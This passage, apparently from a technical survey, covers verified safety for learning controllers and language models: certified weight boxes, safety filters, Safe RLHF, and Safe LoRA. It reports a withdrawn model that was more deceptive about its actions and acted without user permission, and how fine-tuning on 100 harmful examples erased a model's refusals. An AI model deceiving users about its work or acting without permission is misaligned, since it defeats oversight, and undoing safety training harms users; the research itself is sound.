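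SafeAdapt uses the same threshold in every state, based on the state with the most safe actions. If that state has three safe actions, the threshold is 0.75 everywhere, although 0.5 would be enough in a state with only one. SafeAdapt can reduce this disadvantage by sharpening the probabilities before it applies the threshold. For example, if the only safe action scores 0.1 higher than each of three unsafe actions, its probability is about 27%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises this to 99.99% without changing the top choice.

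### Bounds for every network in a box

The box lets each weight differ from its old value by at most a set amount, the half-width. SafeAdapt must show that every network in the box meets the threshold in every critical state. It uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest possible values through the network, layer by layer.

A simple example is a network with an input of 1, one hidden unit and two actions. The hidden unit multiplies the input by 1. The safe action's score is 2 times the hidden value, and the unsafe action's score is 1.5 times the hidden value. If each of the three weights can vary by up to 0.05 in either direction, the hidden value is between 0.95 and 1.05. The safe score is then at least 1.95 × 0.95 ≈ 1.85, and the unsafe score is at most 1.55 × 1.05 ≈ 1.63. The safe action therefore scores higher in every network whose weights are within these ranges.

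With a half-width of 0.1, the safe score could be as low as 1.71 and the unsafe score as high as 1.76, so the proof fails even though every network in this larger box is safe. It fails because the calculation combines the lowest hidden value for one score with the highest for the other, although both scores use the same hidden value. The box is safe up to a half-width of 0.25, but the interval bounds can certify it only up to about 0.091.

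The gap grows with depth. The table shows this for networks with more hidden layers, each with one unit and a weight of 1, and with the same half-width for all weights. The true limit is 0.25 in every row.

| Hidden layers | Largest half-width certified | Share of the safe box's volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.011% |
| 10 | 0.014 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ |

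Loose bounds never make an unsafe box of weights look safe, but they rule out weights that training could have used. This compromise is common because exact verification is NP-hard. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, meaning they may fail to certify a property that holds.

Methods such as CROWN give tighter bounds by tracking how a network's outputs depend on its inputs. SafeAdapt could use them, but they would require more computation and may not always help. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested bounds on the effect of input changes and found that CROWN did better than plain intervals on small models but worse on the language model GPT-2.

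### The largest box

SafeAdapt looks for the box with the greatest volume among those that pass. The volume is proportional to the product of the half-widths, so the algorithm maximises the sum of their logarithms, subject to the safety bound. In the one-hidden-layer example, the hidden weight affects both scores, so giving it a narrower range allows a larger box. If its half-width is 0.048, the other two weights can have half-widths of 0.17 and 0.16, which gives the box about three-quarters more volume than a half-width of 0.091 for all three.

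The search method comes from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2025). Finding the largest safe region is intractable when the region can have any shape, so the method considers only simple shapes such as boxes. Its primal-dual algorithm enlarges the region while adjusting a penalty for breaking the safety bound.

Retraining can then use any gradient-based method. After each update, SafeAdapt clips every weight to its permitted range. If a weight's range is 0.952 to 1.048 and an update takes it to 1.08, clipping brings it back to 1.048. Clipping projects the weights exactly onto the box without a solver. When one weight reaches its limit, the others can still move, so training doesn't stall the way SCPO can when its bank of past updates lacks a useful direction.

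SCPO also estimates a new safe region around the current weights at every update, while SafeAdapt's box stays fixed. Keeping the box fixed prevents small errors from building up, but the box then can't move towards better policies during training. A designer could certify a new box around the current weights whenever training reached the edge of the old one.

### Results on a frozen lake

In the Frozen Lake test environment, an agent has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. Anisimov and colleagues trained a network with about 5,600 weights on a 4 × 4 grid, then retrained it on another with the holes in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

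| Method | Critical states safe, old task | Trajectories safe, old task | Success, old task | Success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

All three methods solved the new task. After ordinary fine-tuning, only one network in ten still avoided the holes on the old grid, and it never reached the goal. The networks still chose safely in 88% of critical states, but one wrong move along the route is enough to end a run. Elastic weight consolidation did better, but a strong enough reward can outweigh its penalty for harmful changes.

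In this experiment, the network's input includes which task it is performing. That makes the problem easier, because the network can learn different behaviour for each grid. In a second environment, the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, and the input doesn't identify the task. None of the retrained networks touched a poisoned apple in rollouts of the old task from the usual starting position, but those trained without SafeAdapt would have chosen an unsafe action in about 7% of critical states. SafeAdapt's networks were safe in every critical state. The proof covers only safety, however, and their reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

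It also does not ensure that the box contains a policy that can do the new task. On an 8 × 8 grid, SafeAdapt succeeded in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the other methods. This is still a good result, given that ordinary fine-tuning left none of the old task's trajectories safe.

However, grids this small don't really need a certified region. Someone could run each candidate network in every critical state and reject it if it ever chose an unsafe action. This exact test would take a fraction of a second, provide the same guarantee and let the weights leave the box, but the experiments don't compare against it. A certified region has a clearer advantage when someone else will retrain the network. The designer can give them the limits on the weights without the labels or the list of states, and the guarantee holds whatever data or algorithm they use.

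### What SafeAdapt doesn't protect

SafeAdapt requires a finite set of states because it has to list every critical one. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a list can't include all their values. For a car, the bounds would have to cover ranges of states as well as ranges of weights, which would make them looser. The labels also have to be complete. If the designer forgets to label a hole, the proof still succeeds, but every network in the box might steer the agent into it.

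The guarantee also assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action. Reinforcement learning normally samples actions at random during training to discover better ones. The network with a 27% probability on its only safe action passes the sharpened test, but would take an unsafe action 73% of the time if it sampled from its original probabilities.

The most important limit is that the guarantee covers only the source task. While the agent learns the new task, it can fall into the new holes as often as any other learner. If it learns on a real machine, the intermediate policies may still cause accidents. The designer could add labels for the new task, but the old policy would then have to be safe on that task from the start.

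### Verifying a simpler policy instead

REVEL, an older method, avoids proofs about neural networks. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) considered it computationally infeasible to verify a network repeatedly during training. REVEL therefore alternates between two kinds of policy. One is symbolic, a simple program that a verifier can check efficiently. For a car, it might be a short list of rules for how hard to brake at each distance. The other combines such a program with a neural network and is easier to improve by gradient steps.

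Each round of REVEL starts from a verified symbolic policy. REVEL converts this policy into the combined form while preserving safety, improves it with safe gradient updates, and projects the result back onto the set of safe symbolic policies. The next round therefore also starts from a verified policy, which completes the inductive step.

The projection can lose some of what the network has learned, because a simple program can't reproduce everything the network does. Anderson and colleagues report that REVEL kept exploration safe in many scenarios where CPO didn't, and that it could find better policies than earlier verified exploration methods. The loss may be small if the designer can describe a good policy in simple rules, but it is hard to see what the symbolic policy would be for a task that needs a network to interpret camera images.

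### Proofs over a limited number of steps

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) verifies the network, but only over a finite number of steps. It uses reachability analysis, which starts with a set of states and, at each step, calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach next. If these sets stay within the constraints for n steps, so does every run that begins in the starting set.

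Loose bounds are a problem here too, because they widen at each step. In the earlier example system, xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, the backup controller applies −1.5x, capped at 0.5 in size, which halves any state between −0.3 and 0.3. Simple intervals treat the state and the action as unrelated, so they put the next state anywhere between −1.05 and 1.05. After another step, the interval runs from −2.6 to 2.6, outside the permitted range of −2 to 2, although the real state moves toward zero.

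Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. With pieces 0.01 wide, the bounds on the next state are −0.165 and 0.165, close to the true range of −0.15 to 0.15. But this takes 60 pieces for one state variable and would take 3,600 for two.

The 2024 paper combines modern bounding tools with several ways to make the problem easier. Training starts with a short horizon and gradually lengthens it. Different controllers handle different starting states, so no single network has to be safe for every starting state. Since each update changes the weights only slightly, the verifier can reuse earlier results.

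The paper reports large improvements over other safe learning methods, with both fixed and moving obstacles, and safety throughout the episode in practice. It acknowledges that its guarantee is clearly weaker than that of an invariant set, since a violation could still occur just after the last verified step. The proof also relies on a neural network model of the system's dynamics, so it applies to the real system only as far as that model is accurate.

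### How large a network can be verified

An annual competition is a good guide to what verification tools can do. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

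The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but size is only part of the difficulty. The table shows how much the proofs have to cover.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | ring-shaped regions of states |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | a whole bounded state space |
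| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of aircraft states |
| Image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | changes to the pixels of one image |

Lasting safety requires the kind of proof in the second row, which covers every state in which the policy might act. The networks in that row are tens of thousands of times smaller than the image classifier.

Computing time is also an obstacle. In a separate test of image classifiers, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. For one pair of networks trained on the same task, the share of unsettled problems was 6.6% with the narrower network and 14.3% with the wider one.

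For small controllers, though, the objection that led to REVEL has weakened. The competition allowed about 90 seconds for each control-system certificate. If a tool could verify every update within that time, a training run of 1,000 updates would need up to about 25 hours of verification, which is practical.

The software can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. A false proof of safety would be especially harmful for a certified region, because every later update relies on that proof.

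All of these problems fix the weights and vary the inputs. SafeAdapt has to vary the weights, which is harder in theory. Each layer after the first then multiplies unknown weights by unknown values from the layer before, whereas with fixed weights it multiplies those values by known numbers. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding safety over a box of weights belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder than the usual check over inputs. Finding a failure remains hard even if every unit only adds up its weighted inputs and each weight can vary only slightly. These results concern the worst case, so particular networks may be much easier to check.

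*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) shows what current tools can prove about a network when its weights vary. The network tested recognises handwritten digits and has five hidden layers and about 1.6 million weights. In one test, every weight in a single layer could change by up to 0.2% of that layer's range of weights, about as much as rounding the weights to 8 bits would change them. The paper's method proved that the network would still classify 69 of 100 images correctly, while an older method with looser bounds proved this for only 13. For the remaining images, the bounds were too loose to show whether the network would still be correct.

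Each of these proofs covers one layer and one image. The proofs require much more computation when the layer is wide or several layers can vary, and ordinary training changes all layers at once.

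## Does a backup plan at run time make the network's own safety unnecessary?

It is hard to prove anything about a network whose weights keep changing, so some designs instead check each action the network proposes. Engineers call the checker a safety filter, or sometimes a shield. It allows an action if it can verify that the system can stay safe afterwards, and otherwise substitutes one already known to be safe. A badly trained network then makes the machine slow or clumsy, but not dangerous.

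### The network proposes and the filter decides

Hose, Köhler and colleagues developed a filter for systems that would otherwise use model predictive control (*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, 2023). Searching for the best plan at every step can take too long, so they trained a network to output a whole plan. Checking that plan takes only one simulation with the model. Clement, Farsang and colleagues kept this design but trained the network without examples from a conventional planner (*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, 2026).

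At each time step, the filter does the following:

- It simulates the network's plan from the present state and checks that every action and state satisfies the constraints and that the last state is in the terminal set.
- It compares the plan's cost with that of the backup plan, which is the previous plan shifted by one step, with the backup controller's action added at the end.
- If the proposal passes both checks, the filter carries out its first action. Otherwise, it carries out the first action of the backup plan.

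The plan it selects, once shifted, becomes the next backup plan.

Suppose the braking car is again at position 10 with speed 3, and the network always proposes to coast for one step and then brake fully. If we ignore the cost check, the filter accepts the first proposal but rejects the second, because another step of coasting would leave too little room to stop before the wall at 15. The filter keeps rejecting the network's proposals until the car has slowed to speed 2, when there is just enough room to coast for one more step.

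### Why the proof holds for any network

The filter always selects either the backup plan or a proposal that has passed the check. If the backup plan is acceptable, the selected plan is too, and shifting the selected plan forward one step in the usual way gives an acceptable backup plan for the next step. By induction over time steps, the system never violates a constraint if the first backup plan is acceptable.

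This argument doesn't depend on the network's quality, so it holds even if the network outputs random numbers. Training can also change the weights at any time, even during a run, because the backup plan is a stored list of actions that doesn't depend on them, so the argument needs no induction over updates.

The filter also avoids the problem of untested states, which arises in SCPO because its acceptance test has to sample states in advance. The filter only has to check one plan, from the system's current state.

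The cost check is meant to make the system settle at its target. Suppose the selected plan has a cost of 10, and its first step accounts for 2. The shifted plan then has a cost of at most 8. Hose and colleagues accept a new proposal only if its cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. Near the target, both costs are almost zero, and this strict test rejects good proposals over tiny differences.

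Clement and colleagues therefore allow a proposal to cost slightly more than the backup plan. In their experiments, the allowance is at most 0.01 and at most 90% of the cost of the step just taken. The selected plan's cost still falls at each step by at least a tenth of that step's cost, so the system settles. A constant allowance of 0.01 wouldn't guarantee this, because the plan's cost could stop falling once each step costs less than 0.01. The system would still be safe, since the constraint check doesn't depend on cost.

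### How often the filter used the backup

Clement and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm reaching into a shelf. The networks violated a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs without the filter and in none with it. A decision took less than half a millisecond, while conventional planning took 12 to 35 milliseconds on average.

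The first column of the table shows that the filter carried out the network's proposal at nearly every step. The other two columns give the extra cost compared with conventional planning, in a test that started from a deliberately poor first plan.

| Task | Proposals used | Extra cost, backup plan only | Extra cost, network and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 99.1% | 11.2% | 0.85% |
| Chain of masses | 98.7% | 70.6% | 0.88% |
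| Vehicle | 98.3% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| Robot arm | 97.2% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

The network clearly helped when the first plan was poor. But when a conventional planner made the first plan using the true cost, following that plan without the network raised the cost by at most 1.6%. On the robot arm, following the plan did slightly better than the network. The simulated system matched the model exactly, so a good plan never needed revising.

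The backup's share of the decisions depends on the filter's cost test as well as the constraints, so it doesn't directly measure how dangerous the network is. On the robot arm, the filter used only 4.4% of the proposals with the strict cost test, compared with about 97% with the allowance, even though the constraints were the same.

The experiments of Hose and colleagues show this more starkly. In a chemical reactor, their filter used the backup 48.8% of the time, almost always because of cost, although the unfiltered network was safe in 99.9% of runs. On a quadcopter, the filter used the backup only 8.16% of the time, but the unfiltered network was safe in just 84.8% of runs. In one of those runs, the network's plans were acceptable for 0.6 seconds and then became unsafe. The unfiltered quadcopter crashed into a wall, while the filtered one avoided it by using the backup for three steps.

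### What the filter needs to start with

The induction needs a first backup plan. Hose and colleagues suggest starting the system in a steady state, where a plan is easy to write down, or solving the planning problem in advance for a known starting state. The network's own proposal also works if it passes the check, as it did in 72% of test states on the quadcopter. If it doesn't pass, they mention that in practice one can run the network unfiltered until it produces an acceptable plan, but the system has no guarantee during that time.

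The filter also needs a terminal set in which the backup controller is known to be safe. Clement and colleagues establish this for the vehicle and the robot arm. For the quadcopter and the chain of masses, they only check a dense sample of states, so the guarantee for those systems depends on the controller also being safe from the states between the samples. SCPO's grid has the same gap, but the backup controller here is simple and never changes, so the check doesn't have to be repeated after each update.

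### Building the network's error into the constraints

A designer may want to use the network without a check at every step. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) start with a predictive controller that stays safe even if every action is wrong by up to some amount ε. They then train a network to imitate it and show that the network's error never exceeds ε, so the controller's safety guarantee also covers the network.

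To tolerate these errors, the controller has to plan with stricter limits, which can remove much or all of the permitted range. In the earlier example system, xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, an error of 0.01 in each action can make the state differ from its prediction by 0.01 after one step, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After eight steps, the difference can reach 2.55, more than the permitted distance of 2 from zero, so a controller that planned this far ahead would have no acceptable plans. For a simulated drone with a 30-step horizon, Alsmeier and colleagues calculate that the stricter limits remove 31% of the permitted range of altitudes and 37% of the range of speeds by the end of the plan. Feedback within the predictions can slow the growth of the error, but only under further conditions.

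To bound the network's error between training states, they use slopes again. If the error at a training state is at most ε_D, then at a distance r from it the error is at most

ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN) · r

where L_MPC and L_NN are the steepest slopes of the controller and the network. In their main experiment, on a simulated chemical reactor, the permitted error was 0.05, ε_D was 0.01 and the slopes were about 3.15 and 3.5. Every state therefore had to be within 0.006 of a training state. With four state variables, this took 6.4 million training states.

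The designer can retrain the network and use any new version that meets the limits on ε_D and L_NN. Checking a new version means evaluating it at all 6.4 million states.

The resulting guarantee is partly deterministic and partly probabilistic. The bound at any one state is deterministic, but it requires a training state that is close enough and lies in the same region where the controller's action changes gradually. A predictive controller can switch abruptly, for example from passing a post on the left to passing it on the right, and the slope bound fails at the switch.

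To cover a whole run, Alsmeier and colleagues assume that such exceptional states form a very thin set, like a line on a sheet of paper, and that a small random disturbance with a continuous distribution acts on the system at every step. The chance of landing exactly on one of these states is then zero, so the network stays safe with probability one. By contrast, Hose and colleagues describe in earlier work a guarantee with 95% or 99% confidence. Designers test the network on random runs and infer that its error is probably small enough, so some chance of a faulty action remains.

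"Probability one" still depends on conditions that are hard to verify. Near a switch, the closest training state may be on the other side of it, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a fine grid doesn't rule this out. They enforce the limit on the network's slope during training, but they estimate the controller's slope from 10,000 sampled states, which tends to give too low a value.

In tests from 100 starting states, the network violated no constraints and was about 35 times as fast as the controller. Its largest error was 0.0009, less than a fiftieth of the permitted 0.05. The network was evidently much more accurate than the proof could assume, so the controller kept a larger margin from the constraints than it needed.

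### Changing the planner while it runs

In all of these designs, the model, the constraints and the terminal set stay fixed while the network changes. If learning also changes the predictive controller's parameters, the induction over updates is needed again. Gros and Zanon (*Learning for MPC with Stability & Safety Guarantees*, 2020) show that it isn't enough for each version of the controller to be safe by itself.

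Suppose the car's planner may brake at up to 1 unit, and learning lowers this limit to 0.8 for a smoother ride. Each planner is safe from any state where it has a plan. But at position 10 and speed 3, the old planner can stop the car at 14.5, while the new one can't stop it before 15.6, which is beyond the wall. If the change takes effect in this state, the new planner has no acceptable plan.

The new parameters must therefore define a planner that is recursively feasible from some set of starting states, using a model that allows for every transition observed so far. They may take effect only when the system is in that set. Each planner then takes over in a state from which it can continue safely, so the induction over time steps still holds after the change.

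The designer can run the old and new planners side by side and switch as soon as the new one finds a plan, which roughly doubles the computation until the switch. If the old planner brakes the car fully, the new one can take over when the speed has fallen to 2, at position 12.5. From there, braking at 0.8 stops the car exactly at the wall.

The right moment may never come. A controller might keep a machine running at a speed that the new parameters don't allow, for instance, and learning would then be stuck. Gros and Zanon offer two remedies:

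- **Make the change smaller.** If the new planner has no plan after a set number of attempts, the algorithm shrinks the update and tries again. For the car, lowering the braking limit only to 0.9 would allow an immediate switch, because the car could still stop at 15.
- **Restrict the update in advance.** The algorithm considers only parameters under which every state that the system could reach at the next step has a plan. It can then update the parameters at every step.

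They prove that neither remedy leaves learning stuck forever if the set of states with a plan changes gradually with the parameters and random disturbances keep the state moving. In their example, learning improves control near the target but halves the largest available action, from 9 to 4.5. The usable starting states then range from −4.4 to 0.1, instead of from −8.9 to 0.1. Starting from −8, the system moves slowly towards its target under the old parameters but would drift away under the new ones. Both remedies reached the best parameters safely, but restricting the updates was slower because the early changes weakened the controller while the system was still far from the target.

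Frequent parameter updates can also keep the system from settling. Gros and Zanon prove that it still settles if each update closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the best parameters. Progress is rarely that steady when the data are noisy. Their weaker result is that the disturbance caused by the updates is bounded and fades once the updates stop.

### When the model is wrong

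The filters in Clement and colleagues' work and Hose and colleagues' work both assume that the real system behaves exactly like its model. Hose and colleagues leave model errors to future work. Suppose the car's brakes deliver only 90% of the modelled force. The filter lets the car coast for one step because, in the model, the car can still stop at 14.8. With the weaker brakes, the car needs 5 units to stop from position 10.3, so it hits the wall. The backup plan also fails, because it relies on the same brakes.

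A robust filter plans for the weakest brakes its designer allows for. With 90% of the force, full braking from position 10 stops the car exactly at 15, so this filter would not let the car coast at all. The designer's allowance for error therefore determines both how safe the filter is and how much freedom the network has.

No amount of data can prove that such an allowance is large enough. Gros and Zanon express this by assigning a probability to the claim that the model covers everything the real system can do, and the controller is then safe with at least that probability. A single observed transition outside the model's range disproves the claim.

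In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) set an allowance for model error on a small drone. In simulation, they used the largest error they observed. On the real drone, the largest error was 0.127, but they treated the biggest errors as outliers and set the allowance at 0.052. They also let the filter exceed its limits slightly, at a penalty, so that it could always find an action. These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover errors larger than the allowance, such as the 0.127 they measured.

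Noisy measurements cause a similar problem because the filter simulates each plan from the measured state. Conventional planning's success rate fell by 49 percentage points when the robot arm's measured joint angles had errors of up to a thousandth of a radian and its measured joint speeds had similarly small errors. Clement and colleagues' unfiltered network kept its 91% success rate with errors ten times as large. The comparison doesn't show how the filtered network would have performed, but the part of a system that has the proof can be more sensitive to noise than a part without one.

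A filter can also learn from experience without a model. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) describes one that worked on a real soft robotic limb. According to the paper, the filter has no safety guarantee when learning is imperfect, and it could halt the robot if safety and the task conflict strongly.

### What a network learns behind a filter

If a filter is active during training, it hides the network's mistakes. A car's network might learn to accelerate all the time because the filter always brakes before the car hits a wall. The network earns a good reward and causes no accidents, but the car would crash if someone switched the filter off.

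Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence in a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. They trained networks with the filter in the loop and penalized each correction the filter made in proportion to its square. They tested the networks with and without the filter. The table gives the average tracking scores, out of a maximum of 250.

| Training | Weight of the penalty | Score with filter | Score without filter |
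|---|---|---|---|
| With filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| Without filter | none | 200.2 | 222.1 |

With a light penalty, the networks flew well with the filter on but could barely follow the path without it. With a penalty weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the average score, though the results varied much more. The best score with the filter came from a network that depended on it heavily, so a designer who looked only at that score would choose a network that fails when the filter is off.

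A good score without the filter doesn't mean the drone was safe. All the networks violated constraints when tested without it, although heavier penalties made violations less common. The path extended slightly beyond the permitted positions, so a network could track it more closely by leaving them. This probably helps explain why the network trained without a filter scored highest when tested without one.

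There are still good reasons to train with the filter. Networks trained this way violated constraints in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% for the network trained without a filter or a penalty. The remaining violations came from letting the filter exceed its limits slightly. Each training step took about five times as long, but training needed far fewer steps. In tests on a real drone, training with the filter improved the score by up to 20%.

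Theory also supports keeping the same filter throughout. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network trained behind a filter and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. This result doesn't apply if the filter is removed after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the network learns to avoid unnecessary corrections because its training includes their effects on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports the same trend in a drifting vehicle, whose filter made fewer corrections as training progressed.

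A designer who can guarantee that a valid filter is always running doesn't need the network itself to be safe. If the filter might fail, or someone might copy the network into a machine without one, the designer has to test the network alone, and heavily penalizing the filter's corrections during training is a sensible precaution.

The separation between the network and the filter also no longer holds when the filter is a neural network that keeps learning. In *FAITH* (2026), the filter trains alongside the policy, on stored data that include earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe moments. This makes the filter less likely to forget dangers that the policy no longer encounters. But an update could still make the filter accept an action that it used to block, so the induction over updates would have to cover the filter instead of the policy.

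## Do these guarantees carry over to language models?

The safety filters for cars and drones need a model of the physics and a constraint written as a formula. A language model usually has neither, because no equation predicts how a user will reply and nobody has a formula for a harmful answer.

A language model is also a policy, whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. A rollout can be a single response to a prompt, or a long run in which the model writes code, uses other software and reads the results. Safety by induction would require a safe initial model, a measurable constraint, a limit on how much one update can change the model's behaviour, and tests that cover the situations the model will encounter.

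### Starting from a safe model

SCPO's policy begins as a copy of the backup controller. Cao and colleagues took this idea from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from work on language models. LoRA is an efficient way to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on new data. It freezes the model's weights and adds a small trainable part whose output is initially zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when fine-tuning begins.

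Unlike the backup controller, a language model doesn't come with a proof of safety. A chatbot could start from a model that refuses every request, which would be safe but useless. In a long task, even refusing can be unsafe. For example, a model does damage if it stops after deleting a database's old records but before writing the new ones.

In practice, developers fall back on the last model they considered good enough. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. This resembles an acceptance test that rejects a candidate and keeps the old weights. But nobody has proved that GPT-6 Astra is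 safe, so keeping it preserves only whatever safety it already had.

### A learned score in place of a measurement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models on people's judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

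Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harm. Their reward model scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is, with positive costs meaning harmful. They would ideally require a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Since this is hard to guarantee, they constrain the average instead:

E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

Here C is the cost model, x is a prompt, y is the language model's response and d adjusts how strict the limit is. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49. With d = 0, the language model satisfies the constraint despite the one very harmful response.

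Training enforces the limit through a penalty whose weight rises when the average cost is too high and falls when it is low enough. The model can exceed the limit before the weight has risen enough, so the intermediate models are not guaranteed to meet it. On the evaluation prompts, people judged 53.08% of the first model's responses harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. This is a large improvement, but an induction would have to start from a safe model and show that each round keeps it safe.

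The cost model's measurement of safety is less certain than a measurement of a car's position. In the last two rounds, the cost model classified about 85% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. The labelers agreed with each other on safety only about two-thirds of the time. Training can also exploit the cost model's mistakes, because it penalizes a harmful response no more than a harmless one if the cost model scores both as harmless.

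Dai and colleagues reduce this problem by training new reward and cost models in each round, using responses from the current language model. From the second round, they also add prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful responses. These steps are sensible, but they change the constraint, so an induction would have to start again each round.

### A held-out test of the final model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a held-out test of the Seldonian kind. During training, they make the cost limit deliberately strict, so that the finished model is likely to pass. They then score its responses to prompts reserved for the test and return the model only if

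average cost + t · s/√m ≤ τ

where τ is the permitted average cost, s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of responses and t depends on the required confidence. With 4,000 responses, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the average has to be about 0.1 below the limit. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

The theorem limits the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ. It assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for a large sample, and that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection and that harmful prompts may become more common.

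Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only an average score. The meaning of that score is also less clear than in Safe RLHF, where the cost model learns from "safe" and "unsafe" labels as well as from comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so this training doesn't determine which score separates harmless responses from harmful ones, and someone has to check that τ is set correctly.

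The theorem treats "No Solution Found" as safe by definition. A developer who gets that result may go back to a base model, but if that model resembles the one in the Safe RLHF experiment, more than half of its responses to difficult prompts could be harmful.

In 30 trials with a permitted error of 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. A true error rate of 9.5% would produce this result about 5% of the time, so the trials only just support the 10% limit. The trials also resampled the same data. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment suggests that the strict training limit works but does not show the test catching an unsafe model.

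In a separate experiment with one trial per limit, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the high-confidence method met limits of −9 and −12. This is useful evidence that the stricter training matters, but one trial per limit is too few to reliably estimate how often either method fails.

The guarantee covers one final model. To cover every update, a developer would have to test each new model and divide the permitted error among the tests, as with robots. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called RAD that constrains the distribution of costs instead of just the average, which could address the problem of rare but severe responses. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. It therefore doesn't require an induction over updates, but it still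 relies on a learned cost.

### How quickly fine-tuning can undo safety

A useful limit on the change per update would have to account for how easily language models lose their safety training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. With their settings, this took only 100 updates, and LoRA changed two of the weight matrices in each layer. The share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 3% to 96%.

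If the rise was even, each update added less than one percentage point, so all 100 updates would have passed an acceptance test that compared each model with its predecessor and allowed a rise of one point.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. After fine-tuning on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, the model failed to refuse 87% of harmful requests. This figure counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, so it can include answers that are evasive but harmless. GPT-4's harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.06 to 2.25, compared with 4.66 after training on the harmful examples. The ordinary instructions evidently did some damage, but less than the refusal figure alone suggests.

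### Projecting onto an alignment subspace

Safe LoRA tries to repair the model after fine-tuning. It compares a model that has had safety training with one that hasn't, such as the chat and base versions of Llama-2, and subtracts their weights:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

Hsu and colleagues assume that V identifies a safety-related subspace, a set of directions in which the weights can change without making the model less safe. For each layer, Safe LoRA projects the fine-tuning update onto this subspace. It keeps the original update if the two point in nearly the same direction, and otherwise uses the projected one.

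The table shows how many harmful requests Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 3.0%.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | 86.7% | 6.7% |

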